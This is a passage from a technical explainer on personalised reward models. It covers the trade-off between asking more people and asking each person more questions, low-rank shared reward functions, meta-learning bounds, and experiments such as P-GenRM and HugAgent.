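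(Chen and colleagues actually use a single count for n and s. Strictly, then, their theorem covers newcomers who answer as many questions as each earlier person did. Experiments often ask newcomers far fewer, as when LoRe used 45 answers from each earlier person and 9 from each new one.)

The formula gives the number of answers the newcomer needs to reach a fixed accuracy as N grows. Suppose the two parts must add up to 0.5, again with D = 50 and K = 5 and ignoring constants.

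| People asked (N) | Error inherited from the shared part | Answers from the newcomer (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 0.50 | no number is enough |
| 20,000 | 0.43 | about 1,110 |
| 100,000 | 0.19 | 53 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.06 | 26 |
| no limit | 0 | 20 |

With 20,000 people, the error inherited from their answers uses up most of the allowed error, so the newcomer's own weights must be estimated very precisely. Growing to 100,000 people cuts s, the number of answers needed from the newcomer, by a factor of about 20. Another tenfold increase only halves s, which can never go below 20. With accuracy held fixed, s itself falls as N rises, not just the average over everyone.

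### What the upper bounds leave open

The PAL theorems give an upper bound on the error but don't show that the error ever reaches it. A falling bound is therefore weaker evidence than a fall in the number of queries a new person needs, because that number might have been low from the start. Park and colleagues' result is stronger in this respect because it includes a matching lower bound.

The guarantees can be loose because their constants are large. Chen and colleagues measure error on a scale from 0 to 1, so a bound above 1 is uninformative. Their bound for new people multiplies the inherited error by 18 and by a number that depends on how steeply the penalty changes with reward. Even if that number is 1, the bound stays above 1 until N passes 1.2 million in the example with D = 50 and K = 5. The theorem for people already asked has a factor of 12, and with N = 1,000 its bound stays above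 1 until each person has given more than 1,100 answers.

In practice, far fewer answers are enough than the theorems require. In simulations by Chen and colleagues with five prototypes, predictions for newcomers who gave 40 answers, or eight per weight, were about as accurate as predictions for people already asked. The theorems show which count affects which part of the error, but a developer could not use them to decide how many questions to ask.

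Excess error is measured against the best model of the same kind, so it can be zero even when that model predicts badly and people remain dissatisfied. This can happen if nobody's preferences fit the low-rank assumption. Chen and colleagues acknowledge one version of this problem. Someone who wants 500-word replies can't be a blend of prototypes at 100 and 300 words, because weights that are positive and sum to 1 never produce a value outside that range. More answers from this person would raise their estimated ideal to at most 300 words.

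Both theorems also assume that the options in each question are random points on a sphere. Two replies to the same prompt usually have much in common, so a real question may reveal less about a person's weights than a random one would. The theorem for new people also assumes that they come from the same population as the earlier people.

### Learning to learn

These results draw on the theory of *learning to learn*, which studies how experience with many tasks can make the next task easier. In preference learning, each person is a task. Chen and colleagues adapted their proof for new people from *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning* (Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes, 2015), which has a bound with the same two parts. One part shrinks as the number of tasks grows, and the other shrinks with more examples from the new task.

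Maurer and colleagues explain why the number of examples from each earlier task has no effect on the first of these. In an extreme case, each person only ever faces one question and always gives the same answer. Asking 1,000 such people 100 times each would produce 100,000 answers but only 1,000 pieces of information. A theorem that covers such populations can't guarantee that repeated questions help.

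Stronger assumptions remove the limitation. Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, assume that the earlier tasks cover the kinds of input that will appear in the new one, and that the earlier tasks' weights are varied enough to reveal all K shared functions. In the notation used here, the squared error for a newcomer is then of order

DK/(Nn) + K/s.

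All Nn earlier answers now help to learn the shared functions. Tripuraneni and colleagues reached nearly the same result at about the same time, with DK² in place of DK. Learning the newcomer's preferences from their own answers alone would give an error of order D/s.

Suppose again that D = 50 and K = 5, with 45 answers from each of 1,000 earlier people and 9 from the newcomer. The shared functions contribute 250/45,000, or about 0.006, to the error, and the newcomer's own weights contribute 5/9, or about 0.56. Learning from the newcomer's answers alone would give an error of 50/9, or about 5.6, which is about ten times the total. If these assumptions hold, almost all the remaining error comes from having only 9 answers from the newcomer, so collecting more from earlier people would make little difference.

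However, both results are about numerical responses, and choices contain less information. For example, Tripuraneni and colleagues' method squares each response and looks for the directions in which the squares are unusually large. If half of people love long replies and half hate them, their responses to length average out to zero, but the squares are large whenever a reply is long or short. The method can therefore discover that length matters even when nobody has answered enough questions to reveal their own taste. With choices, each answer is +1 or −1, so its square is always 1 and provides no information. The system would have to compare several answers from the same person instead.

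Maurer and colleagues also studied yes-or-no answers without noise, and proved that shared learning can beat learning each person separately. Their proof requires K, the number of shared functions, to be much smaller than the number of answers per person, and that number to be much smaller than D, the number of dimensions. It compares an upper bound on the error of shared learning with a lower bound on the error of any method that learns each person separately and has no built-in reason to favour some directions over others. When the options are spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, such a method almost certainly gets at least 31% of pairs wrong after 45 answers. If five shared functions were already known, each person would have only five weights to learn, and 45 answers would provide nine per weight.

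Real options are not spread so evenly, so the potential reduction in queries is smaller than the ratio of 4,096 to 5 suggests. Maurer and colleagues show that it depends on the *effective dimension* of the options, roughly the number of directions in which they vary appreciably. If most of the variation lies along 50 directions, learning one person alone is already closer to a 50-dimensional problem than a 4,096-dimensional one, and five shared functions would reduce the number of queries by a factor of about 10 instead of 800. If the options vary along only about K directions, Maurer and colleagues conclude that learning a shared representation isn't worth the extra computation.

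## Is it better to ask more people or to ask each person more?

A developer who can pay for 1,000 answers could ask 1,000 people one question each, ten people 100 questions each, or anything in between. The theorems on shared reward functions don't show which split is best. PAL's bound for new people depends on the number of people but not on how many answers each gives, while Du and colleagues' bound depends only on the total number of answers. Barreto and colleagues studied the split directly and concluded that the best use of a fixed budget is to get one answer from each of as many people as possible, though they add that this may not always be feasible.

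### The bound

Their bound limits the gap between a model's average penalty on the collected answers and its average penalty across the whole population. A developer can observe only the first, so a small gap means it is a reliable guide to the second. The penalty is the logarithmic one used to fit Bradley–Terry models, capped and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

Answers from the same person aren't independent, because the model will repeatedly mispredict someone with unusual tastes. Barreto and colleagues therefore average each person's penalties into one number and treat the N averages as the data. These averages are independent if the developer picks people at random.

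The averages differ for two reasons. The model suits some people better than others, and V_between is the variance this causes across people. The penalty also varies from answer to answer for the same person, with variance V_within, and averaging n answers divides that by n. Each person's average therefore has a variance of V_within/n + V_between, and averaging over N people divides the whole sum by N. Bernstein's inequality, a standard result on how far an average can stray from its expected value, converts this variance into a bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most about

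√(2g(V_within/n + V_between)/N), where g = ln(2/δ).

If N stays fixed, asking each person more questions shrinks V_within/n toward zero but leaves V_between/N unchanged. With ten people, a V_between of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the bound can't fall below 0.19 unless more people are added.

Multiplying out the variance for N people giving n answers each gives V_within/(Nn) + V_between/N. If the total number of answers, Nn, is fixed, the split has no effect on the V_within term. The V_between term shrinks with every extra person, so one answer each always gives the smallest bound. The table shows a budget of 1,000 answers with V_within = 0.2 and V_between = 0.05. The exact bound includes extra terms that matter when there are few people.

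| People (N) | Answers each (n) | Approximate bound | Relative to one answer each | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.043 | 1 | 0.044 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.072 | 1.7 | 0.085 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.196 | 4.6 | 0.354 |

These figures apply to a single model chosen in advance, but training picks the model that best fits the collected answers, which can make the gap larger. Barreto and colleagues therefore add to g the logarithm of the number of meaningfully different models. Their general estimate of that logarithm is proportional to the product of the number of people in the population, the number of possible prompts, and the square of the number of possible replies. With that estimate, the bound is far above 1 for any realistic N and therefore uninformative. They also prove a much tighter version for logistic regression. The comparison between splits is more useful than the bound's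 absolute size.

### Why one answer per person is too few

A model can have a small gap and still predict poorly. A model that gives every answer a 50% chance is useless, but it has no gap because its penalty is the same on every answer.

As with the chatbot leaderboard, one answer per person isn't enough to tell whether people's preferences differ or are all the same. *P-GenRM* uses three choices per user, on the reasoning that one may be a one-off and two can't establish a pattern.

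Barreto and colleagues' advice allows the developer to draw the same person more than once. Repeated draws from a small population would eventually produce several answers from everybody, but in a large population few people would be drawn twice.

In *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons*, Wang, So and Vinayak (2024) study an ideal-point model in which people share a metric but each person has their own ideal point, given by D coordinates. They prove that D or fewer comparisons per person generally reveal nothing about the metric, even with infinitely many people. This is because each new person adds D unknown coordinates, and some choice of those coordinates will explain D answers under any metric.

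An exception occurs when options fall into groups that each vary in only a few ways. For example, if films within a genre differ along three directions, a few answers about that genre can help reveal the metric within it, and the system can combine the results from different genres.

If people share K features, the minimum depends on K instead of D. Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari and colleagues (2023), in *Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task*, study yes-or-no answers without noise, where each person has K weights and a threshold. With K + 1 answers per person, learning the shared features is impossible in general, because some choice of weights and threshold fits any typical set of K + 1 answers. With K + 2, the wrong shared features make some people's answers impossible to fit. The algorithm picks the features for which this happens least often. (A comparison between two replies needs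 no threshold, so the equivalent numbers for preferences should be one lower.)

Asking each person so few questions takes an enormous number of people. For K = 5, D = 50 and an error of 0.1, the upper bound on the number of people needed is about 4 trillion if each gives seven answers, ignoring constants. If each gives about 1,150 answers, the bound falls to roughly 12.5 million people. Real populations may be far easier than these worst cases, but asking each person close to the minimum number of questions is clearly not always efficient.

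### Bringing adaptation into the bound

Barreto and colleagues' bound applies directly to people already asked. To extend it to newcomers, they treat adaptation as part of the model, so only the shared parameters count as learned in training. The model predicts a person's answer by first fitting their personal weights to s of their other answers. If training works this way too, the bound covers the error after adaptation.

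Each person then has to supply a support set and at least one further answer to check the prediction, so the minimum is s + 1 answers. This changes the best split. Suppose everybody gives 10 support answers and n answers for checking. A budget of 1,000 pays for 1,000/(10 + n) people, and the approximate bound is smallest when

n = √(10 × V_within/V_between),

which is about 6 with the variances used above.

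| Checking answers each | Total answers each | People (approx.) | Bound relative to the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 91 | 1.44 |
| 6 | 16 | 62 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 20 | 50 | 1.02 |
| 40 | 50 | 20 | 1.44 |
| 90 | 100 | 10 | 1.98 |

This is only a rough guide, because adaptation would change both variances and a larger support set would also improve the predictions, an improvement that a bound on the gap doesn't measure. Still, asking each person 16 or 20 questions is better here than asking 11 or 100.

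Cai and colleagues train a model in a similar way. For each earlier person, they start from a common set of weights, adjust them to fit that person's support set, and measure the penalty on the person's remaining answers. They then change the starting weights and the shared reward functions to reduce that penalty.

In *How to Distribute Data across Tasks for Meta-learning?*, Cioba, Bromberg and colleagues (2021) studied how best to divide a fixed budget of labels between tasks. For linear regression, they showed that the best number of labels per task is proportional to the number of parameters and stays constant once the budget is large, so any extra budget should go to new tasks. In tests on two image collections, the best number settled at about 7 labelled images per class for one and 10 for the other (35 and 50 per five-class task), although nearby splits did almost as well.

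When Cioba and colleagues gave each image a 20% chance of a random label, the best number of labels per task rose. But when they mixed clean and noisy tasks, giving more labels to the clean ones worked slightly better. If people behave like these tasks, a developer should ask extra questions of the respondents who answer consistently. The exact numbers may not apply to preference learning, because the tasks involved sorting images rather than predicting tastes.

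### The reward-feature model

Barreto and colleagues also built a low-rank model, which they call a *reward-feature model*. They fitted it in the same two stages as LoRe, but its weights can be negative, so the model can represent someone who dislikes what a feature measures.

They tested it on UltraFeedback, a dataset of prompts and chatbot replies with 60,829 training examples and 985 test examples. Each synthetic person either liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a reply, such as its length, share of adverbs, or share of words that are synonyms of words in the prompt. This allows 2^13, or 8,192, different people. A person always chose the reply with the higher total across these properties, which the model was not given.

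The experimenters varied the number of earlier people from 20 to 100 and always tested on 500 held-out people. They controlled how much people agreed by changing the probability that a person likes each property. At 50%, tastes are as varied as possible. At the default of 70%, two random people still disagree about any given property 42% of the time.

The next table shows accuracy on held-out people with 60 earlier people and 32 learned features. A global reward model scored 62.6% in the same setting.

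| Answers from the newcomer (s) | Accuracy | Points gained per extra answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% | – |
| 3 | 57.5% | 1.3 |
| 5 | 58.9% | 0.7 |
| 10 | 70.5% | 2.3 |
| 30 | 76.6% | 0.3 |
| 50 | 77.7% | 0.06 |
| 90 | 79.0% | 0.03 |

With five answers or fewer, the personalised model did worse than the global one, so a developer would do better to keep the global model until a newcomer has answered somewhere between 5 and 10 questions. After 30 answers, further questions added very little, though the 30-answer score is uncertain by about eight points either way. These synthetic people never contradicted themselves, so a perfect model could have scored 100%. The remaining errors probably come partly from imperfect shared features, which more answers from the newcomer can't fix.

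Accuracy rose with the number of earlier people, as the bound predicts. But Barreto and colleagues lengthened training in proportion to the number of people, so each person gave about the same number of answers and the total grew. The experiment therefore shows that adding people helps, but not that a developer should ask existing people fewer questions in order to add new people. Each person also gave far more than one answer. In the default setting, training used 192,000 answers, or about 3,200 per person.

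More agreement helped the global model considerably. The personalised model hardly changed as long as it had at least 32 features.

The experiment also shows the value of recording who gave each answer. Barreto and colleagues fitted separate weights for each newcomer on the internal features of the global model, which was trained without identities. With 10 answers, this scored 62.9%, almost the same as no personalisation, apparently because that training had not produced features that distinguish people.

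A further test used existing reward models in place of people, eight for UltraFeedback and ten for PersonalLLM. The model learned from all but one of these reward models, then adapted to the remaining one using 50 of its answers. The adapted model matched or beat the global model in most cases. However, the experimenters had removed examples on which two or fewer reward models disagreed with the majority, which leaves more room for personalisation to help.

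### Putting the answers in the prompt

Instead of fitting weights, a language model could be given a person's earlier choices in its prompt. Barreto and colleagues tried this with Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two leading models of 2024. With 10 examples, both performed at about chance on the synthetic people. For a simulated user who cared only about helpfulness, Gemini scored 63.4% with no examples and 62.0% with ten. Both models' predictions seemed to reflect their own ratings of the replies, not the user's.

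In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in small models, even after training them for the task. They swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the user's examples, so the examples described someone with the opposite tastes. About 86% of the previously correct predictions stayed the same. On PersonalLLM, the two prompted models scored 51% and 56%. A method that uses the same examples to update some of the model's weights scored 61% and 63%, and Cai and colleagues' method scored 58% and 57%.

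Those models have only about 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the largest ones. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) tested versions of GPT-5 on a different task, inferring preferences that users had revealed only indirectly in past conversations. The models were right 40–55% of the time. That score isn't comparable with accuracy on pairs, and OpenAI has since released stronger models. It is not yet known whether a current frontier model would still fail Barreto and colleagues' test.

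### Shorter questionnaires in market research

In the 1990s, market researchers were also weighing the number of respondents against the number of questions each one answered. In *conjoint analysis*, respondents judge product descriptions that combine different attributes, and the analyst estimates how much each attribute matters to each respondent. These estimates, called *partworths*, correspond to the coefficients in a reward model. Green, Krieger and Wind call conjoint analysis marketers' favourite way to find out how buyers make trade-offs in *Thirty Years of Conjoint Analysis*.

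The traditional method, least squares, needs more answers from each respondent than there are attributes. In *Hierarchical Bayes Conjoint Analysis*, Lenk and colleagues (1996) tested whether hierarchical Bayes could work with fewer. This method assumes that partworths follow a common distribution across the population. It estimates that distribution from everyone's answers, then combines it with each person's own answers to estimate that person's partworths.

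If the noise in one answer has four times the variance of a partworth across people, the estimate of one person's partworth gives a weight of n/(n + 4) to the average from their own n answers and the rest to the population average. The person's own average gets 20% of the weight after one answer, 50% after 4 and 80% after 16. This kind of sharing across people doesn't require low-rank structure, but it helps less as the person answers more.

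Lenk and colleagues collected respondents' answers to a full set of product descriptions, then randomly deleted some of the answers and tested how well the method performed as fewer remained. It could still estimate individual partworths when too few answers were left for least squares to work.

Machine-learning researchers have often reused a computer-buying survey usually credited to this study. *Learning Task Grouping and Overlap in Multi-task Learning* (2012) describes 190 people who each rated 20 computers from 0 to 10 for how likely they were to buy them. *A Survey on Multi-Task Learning* (2017) gives the number of people as 180. Each computer had 13 features, so estimating a weight for each feature and a baseline rating by least squares would need at least 14 ratings per person. In the 2012 comparison, every method that shared information across people beat fitting each person separately.

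Lenk and colleagues also worked out how to split a fixed budget. If everyone judges the same products, and people differ a lot relative to the noise in their answers, it is best to ask more people fewer questions each. The goal here is to learn how much people vary, which usually takes more than one answer per person. In the single-partworth example, a simplified calculation gives four answers per person as the best number, but it would be one if the goal were only to estimate the population average.

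In their other design, different groups judge different sets of products. Adding people to each group then lets the researcher shorten the questionnaire without losing accuracy.

These calculations assume that questionnaire length doesn't affect answer quality. Lenk and colleagues point out that most research finds answers get worse as questionnaires get longer, and that long questionnaires also reduce response rates. Short questionnaires are therefore more valuable than the calculations suggest. Barreto and colleagues' bound also assumes that a person's hundredth answer is as reliable as their first.

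## What must hold across people and contexts for the saving to appear?

A newcomer can answer fewer questions than the first person did only if earlier people's answers have already revealed the reward functions that make up the newcomer's preferences. The newcomer's weights on those functions must also carry over between contexts for their answers about code to stay useful when the conversation moves to medicine. Collecting more answers does not guarantee either condition.

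### Earlier people have to differ in every way that matters

In the earlier example, the two shared functions were brevity and warmth. Reply a scores 3 on brevity and 0 on warmth, and reply b scores 1 and 4. Suppose every earlier person cares four times as much about brevity as about warmth, and people differ only in how strongly they feel. One person has weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and another has 1.6 and 0.4. We can learn only one function from their answers, a fixed blend that gives reply a 2.4 and reply b 1.6.

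Suppose a new person has weights of 0.3 and 0.7, and so prefers reply b by 3.1 to 0.9. The system can fit only one number for this person, a multiplier on the blend. Any positive multiplier predicts the wrong choice. A negative one gets this pair right but gets other pairs wrong. For example, if reply c scores 3 and 4 and reply d scores 1 and 0, the new person prefers c, as everybody else does, but a negative multiplier predicts d. Adding another million people like the earlier ones would not help, because their answers would reveal the same blend.

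Kang turns this into a condition on the population. Each entry in a K × K matrix is the product of a person's weights on two shared functions, averaged over everybody. If the matrix has full rank, any error in the shared functions changes somebody's rewards, so that person's answers can reveal it. With two functions, full rank means that the determinant isn't zero. If everybody has weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the determinant is 0.64 × 0.04 − 0.16² = 0. It is also zero if everybody's weights are multiples of those. If half of the people had weights of 0.3 and 0.7 instead, the determinant would be 0.0625.

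Full rank is sufficient but not necessary. Kang's exact condition, *decision-relevant user diversity*, concerns only errors that would change which reply is best for at least one user.

The theorems concern *regret*, the reward a person loses when the system recommends something other than their best reply. Recommending reply b to the person with rewards of 2.4 and 1.6 gives a regret of 0.8. In each round of Kang's procedure, a person arrives with a prompt and the system draws some replies, favouring those it scores highly. The person picks one, and the system refits the shared functions and everybody's weights. Kang proves that if the population is diverse enough, total regret never exceeds a fixed limit. Otherwise, it grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds, for any method that keeps giving every kind of reply some minimum chance. The logarithm only doubles between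 a thousand rounds and a million, but regret could grow faster than that.

For answers collected in advance, Kang proves that the number needed to bring expected regret down to ε grows only as log(1/ε). If 70 more answers halve the regret once, another 70 halve it again. By contrast, halving the error in a person's estimated coefficients takes four times as many noisy answers. Kang's rate is better because it assumes that everybody's best reply leads the runner-up by at least a fixed margin. The system then only has to identify the best reply, not the exact size of its lead, and the chance of getting this wrong falls exponentially with more answers. The proven constants are still large. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and every model with wrong recommendations has an average penalty at least 0.1 above the true model's, the bound halves with every 64,000 or so further answers across all users.

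Both theorems cover a finite set of people who are all in the data, which weakens the case for diversity as a separate requirement. If no answer can reveal an error in the shared functions, the error doesn't change these people's rewards. An error that is very hard to detect changes their rewards only slightly, and the fixed margin keeps such a small change from altering anyone's best reply. The diversity condition thus appears to follow from Kang's other assumptions. The theorem for answers collected in advance omits it, and it is hard to see when the logarithmic lower bound would apply. Diversity matters most for someone outside the data, like the newcomer above, whom the theorems don't cover.

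The fixed margin is also a strong assumption for a chatbot, which can nearly always write a second reply almost as good as its best one. Kang defends the assumption by arguing that people's answers about near-ties are unreliable anyway.

All the experimental evidence comes from simulations. Kang ran the procedure on ten artificial users with ten shared functions for 400,000 rounds, once for each of three settings of how strongly the system favours its current best replies. Most of the regret came from the early rounds, and the last mistakes in the three runs occurred at rounds 102,781, 225,496 and 379,720. Even the earliest of these came after about 10,000 answers per user. The simulated users had clear favourites, with every best reply at least 1.0 ahead of the runner-up. Kang checked that the diversity condition held but did not test a population in which it failed.

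### Minorities

A population can satisfy the full-rank condition and still contain little information about some tastes. In the two-function example, the matrix's smallest eigenvalue measures how much the error that is hardest to detect would change people's rewards on average. It is 0.123 when half of the people have weights of 0.3 and 0.7, but 0.0037, about 34 times smaller, when only 1% do. The determinant is still positive, but the system needs far more answers to separate the two functions.

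A small sample may include no one from the minority. If 1% of the population has an unusual taste, a random group of 20 people (the number in LoRe's Reddit experiment) has an 82% chance of containing none of them. The chance is 37% for 100 people and 0.004% for 1,000. Including one such person is rarely enough, because learning a new shared function from a single person still means solving the D-dimensional problem.

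*P-GenRM*, from a team at Alibaba, includes a check on small groups. The team sorted the PRISM data into clusters of similar preferences, with 18 to 930 examples in each, and measured accuracy in every cluster. Accuracy averaged 65.2% over clusters and 65.3% over examples, which is some evidence that the model is not less accurate for smaller clusters. Individual clusters ranged from 58.1% to 75.1%, though the score for a cluster of 18 examples has a standard error of about 11 points. The check doesn't show how well the model works for people unlike anyone in the training data, because the method assigns every person to the nearest cluster, however far away it is.

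### Tastes that no mixture can express

The model can't represent some new people even when the shared functions are right. For example, someone may want 500-word replies when PAL's prototypes represent preferences for 100 and 300 words. Chen and colleagues suggest learning new prototypes continually as people arrive. Allowing any weights, as Barreto and colleagues do, also removes part of the problem. But if none of the K functions measures humour, no weights will help someone who cares about it.

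For a person like this, accuracy stops improving after a few answers and stays below other people's. A developer who looks only at the average over users may not notice.

Raising K makes the model more flexible, but each extra function adds a weight to estimate from every new person's answers. With noisy answers, going from K = 5 to K = 20 takes about four times as many answers to reach the same error in the weights. If K is too low, some error remains no matter how many answers a person gives. In Chen and colleagues' simulations of a diverse population, a model with several prototypes was about 7% more accurate than one with K = 1.

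The gap between PAL and a global model was larger when the disagreement between users was made extreme. Colour filters were added to some pairs in Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of choices between AI-generated images, so that one group of users preferred red tones and the other blue. With as many filtered pairs as original ones, PAL predicted 95.2% of choices correctly and the global model 75.4%.

On the original Pick-a-Pic data, however, Chen and colleagues found that a single prototype was enough to beat the previous best model. They attribute this to how such datasets are collected. Annotators often follow a strict rubric, so their answers reflect the rubric more than their own tastes, and a small fraction of users supplies a disproportionate share of the data. A low K estimated from such data may therefore be a poor measure of how much people disagree when nobody tells them what to value.

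### How many functions do real people need?

*P-GenRM* measures this indirectly. For each user and situation, a model writes a description of what the user wants, and a second model converts the description into a list of numbers. The developers examined how much of the variation in these lists a limited number of directions could capture, and settled on 50 clusters, called prototypes, because more added little. That is ten times the K = 5 in the worked examples. But the figure of 50 is based on variation in machine-written descriptions rather than in people's choices, and a cluster is not a shared reward function. Two descriptions can be worded differently and still imply the same choice between every pair of replies.

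The P-GenRM paper also measured accuracy with different numbers of prototypes. When scoring a reply, P-GenRM combines several assessments based on the user's own preferences with several based on similar users in the same cluster. The table shows results with eight of the first kind and four of the second. The standard errors are about 1.7 points for Chatbot Arena and 0.7 for PRISM.

| Prototypes | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
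|---|---|---|
| 25 | 73.2% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 74.3% | 67.5% |
| 100 | 73.7% | 67.3% |
| 125 | 73.5% | 67.2% |
| None (eight assessments of the user only) | 73.6% | 65.8% |

The differences between 50, 100 and 125 prototypes are well within the margin of error, though 50 scored best. Similar users also add little beyond what extra computation on the user's own answers can provide. Accuracy was 75.9% and 68.1% with 16 assessments of the user and eight from similar users, and 75.6% and 67.7% with 32 assessments of the user and none from others. With eight similar users alone, it was 66.9% and 57.7%.

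### What a few answers can identify

Wang, So and Vinayak found that D or fewer comparisons per person generally reveal nothing about a shared metric, even if each answer gives exactly how much closer one option is than the other. There is an exception when the options fall into groups that each vary in only a few ways, and it also shows what remains unknown about each person.

When the options in a group vary along r directions, each person behaves as if they had an ideal point within the group, even if their true ideal point lies elsewhere. Wang, So and Vinayak call this substitute a *phantom ideal point*. With exact answers, r + 1 comparisons per person are enough to learn the metric within the group, provided there are at least r(r + 1)/2 people and the questions are suitably chosen. For a group that varies along three directions, four answers from each of six people are enough, whatever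 the size of D.

Building the full metric from groups takes many of them, at least 55 if each group varies along a single direction and D is 10. In simulations with 80 such groups and noisy choices, two answers per person were enough to recover the metric fairly well.

The person's true ideal point remains unknown because locating it still takes about D answers. Answers about one group reveal only the phantom point for that group, so a system that relies on them can be wrong about another group.

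For example, suppose a person's ideal reply has length 2 (in hundreds of words) and formality 3, and that their squared distance from a reply of length x and formality y is

(x − 2)² + (x − 2)(y − 3) + (y − 3)².

The middle term means that a reply can partly make up for being too informal by being longer. This person likes 200 words best among emails, which all have formality 3, but 350 words best among chat messages with formality 0. A system that had learned "200 words" from emails would be wrong about chats. If it knew the metric, it could predict both lengths from the same ideal point.

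### Do a person's weights carry over to new contexts?

In the low-rank model, transfer between contexts requires a person's K weights to stay the same in every context. If they do, the person needs to give about K answers in total, however many contexts the system covers. If each of C contexts needs its own weights, the total is about CK. With K = 5 and C = 10, separate weights raise the total from about 5 answers to about 50.

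The next table also includes an intermediate case, in which three of the five weights stay the same and two change with the context.

| Contexts covered (C) | All weights carry over | Three carry over | None carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| 10 | 5 | 23 | 50 |
| 50 | 5 | 103 | 250 |
| Each further context | 0 | 2 | 5 |

These are minimum numbers of answers. At eight answers per weight, the ratio in Chen and colleagues' simulation, ten contexts would take 40, 184 or 400 answers. The bottom row shows whether each new context takes fewer answers to learn as more contexts are covered. In the last column the number never falls, because the person has to answer five questions for every new context.

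The weights can differ across contexts as long as one set predicts the other. For example, people who like short answers about code might want long ones about their health. If the relation between the two sets of weights is linear, the system needs K², or 25, numbers to describe it, and can learn them from earlier people who answered questions in both contexts. A newcomer's answers about code would then help predict their preferences about health, even though the two are opposite. The system can't learn this relation from a dataset in which each person covers only one topic.

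PAL-B, a version of PAL, handles context differently. Each prototype is a function that takes a prompt and returns an ideal for that prompt, so the ideals change from prompt to prompt while a person's weights stay fixed. Suppose one prototype's ideal length is 50 words for driving directions and 400 for a medical diagnosis, and another's is 100 for directions and 150 for a diagnosis. A person with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 then wants about 63 words for directions and 338 for a diagnosis. Their preferences depend on the context, but the system has only two weights to learn for them.

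This works if people who resemble a prototype in one context resemble it in the others too. Someone who wants 50 words for directions and 150 for a diagnosis doesn't fit, because the first preference requires a weight of 1 on the first prototype, which implies 400 words for the diagnosis. The system would need another prototype or separate weights for each context. Chen and colleagues' theorems don't cover PAL-B. They apply to the simpler version, with each prompt treated as part of the option.

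### Inferring preferences for each situation

P-GenRM sets a user's weights anew for each prompt instead of keeping them fixed. Given three of the user's past choices and a new prompt, a language model writes a description of the user that is specific to that prompt. It then lists weighted criteria and scores each candidate reply against them. The motivating example is a person who wants brevity while driving but more expressive replies in casual settings.

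They trained the model in three stages:

1. It learned to imitate assessments written by OpenAI's o3, after the developers had filtered out the poor ones.
2. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for giving the reply the user had chosen a higher score, and for criteria that matched the user's stated preferences. A second language model judged the match.
3. It practised on increasingly difficult pairs, with a reward only for the correct choice.

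When one PRISM user asked for music recommendations, the model gave helpfulness a weight of 30 out of 100, factuality 20 and fluency 15, and divided the rest among criteria such as creativity. When the same user asked whether people are responsible for their immoral actions, the model raised factuality to 25 and fluency to 20, and added "philosophical engagement" at 15. The model inferred these weights, and nobody asked the user whether their priorities had changed in this way.

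The developers compared a description inferred anew for each situation with a fixed one, using o3 as the judge. On PRISM, accuracy was 56.3% with no description, 58.5% with the fixed one and 63.9% with the adaptive one. On Chatbot Arena, it was 64.5%, 67.7% and 69.1% respectively, and the adaptive description's gain over the fixed one was within the margin of error. The adaptive method also calls for weighted criteria and can use preferences the user stated outright, so adapting to the situation may not explain the whole gain on PRISM.

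P-GenRM uses three of a person's past choices, no matter how many contexts they move through. It relies on the language model's general knowledge to infer the person's preferences in one situation from their choices in another.

The developers tested P-GenRM on LaMP-QA, a set of StackExchange questions unlike its training data. Six language models answered each question. Three models, including two of the six, scored every answer against what the asker had said they needed, and the developers added up the scores to rank the six. P-GenRM, given three of each user's past interactions, then produced its own ranking. The table shows the rank correlation between the two rankings, where 1 is perfect agreement.

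| Judge | Arts | Personal life | Society | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-GenRM (8 billion parameters) | 0.543 | 0.714 | 0.657 | 0.638 |
| Qwen3 (235 billion parameters) | 0.600 | 0.657 | 0.600 | 0.619 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 0.486 | 0.543 | 0.543 | 0.524 |

P-GenRM had the highest average and did much better than its base model, Llama 3.1 of the same size. But a rank correlation over six items can change only in steps of 0.057, and P-GenRM leads Qwen3 by just one step in two categories and trails it by one step in the third. A random ordering of six items scores 0.657 or higher about 9% of the time. The test also ranks the six models by their total scores over all users, so a judge that recognises generally good answers might do well without knowing anything about individuals.

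The test also does not isolate a change of context, because the people, topics and type of task all differ from the training data at once.

### Keeping the person and changing the topic

A cleaner test uses a person's answers on one topic to predict the same person's views on another. *HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) did this with 54 people recruited online and three policy topics: healthcare, surveillance cameras and housing zoning. Each person filled in a questionnaire and answered 8 to 20 questions from an interviewing chatbot. One task was to predict whether the person thought a given factor, such as more reliable technology, would increase or reduce their support for a policy. The other was to predict their position, and how much various reasons mattered to them, after a hypothetical change to the policy. Predictions in this second task counted as correct if they were close enough.

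| Information about the person | Current views | Views after a change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with answers on the same topic | 74.7% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o with answers on another topic | 58.6% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4o with demographic background only | 58.5% | 39.8% |
| None (always the majority's answer) | 65.8% | 58.2% |

For current views, same-topic answers were worth 16 points over demographics and other-topic answers were worth nothing. On the second task, other-topic answers added about 5 points. In both cases GPT-4o would have done better to ignore the person and give the majority's answer. (People who repeated the first task two weeks later matched their own earlier answers 84.8% of the time, so there was room to do better.)

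People's views on healthcare may not predict their views on zoning, or the link may exist and GPT-4o failed to find it. Li and colleagues favour the second explanation, concluding that models match associations within a topic and lack a consistent picture of the person. Their experiment can't settle this, because GPT-4o was given only one person's answers at a time. A model fitted to the other 53 people's answers on both topics could have learned any relation between the topics. The result also comes from a 2024 model, and views on public policy may transfer differently from preferences about how a chatbot writes.

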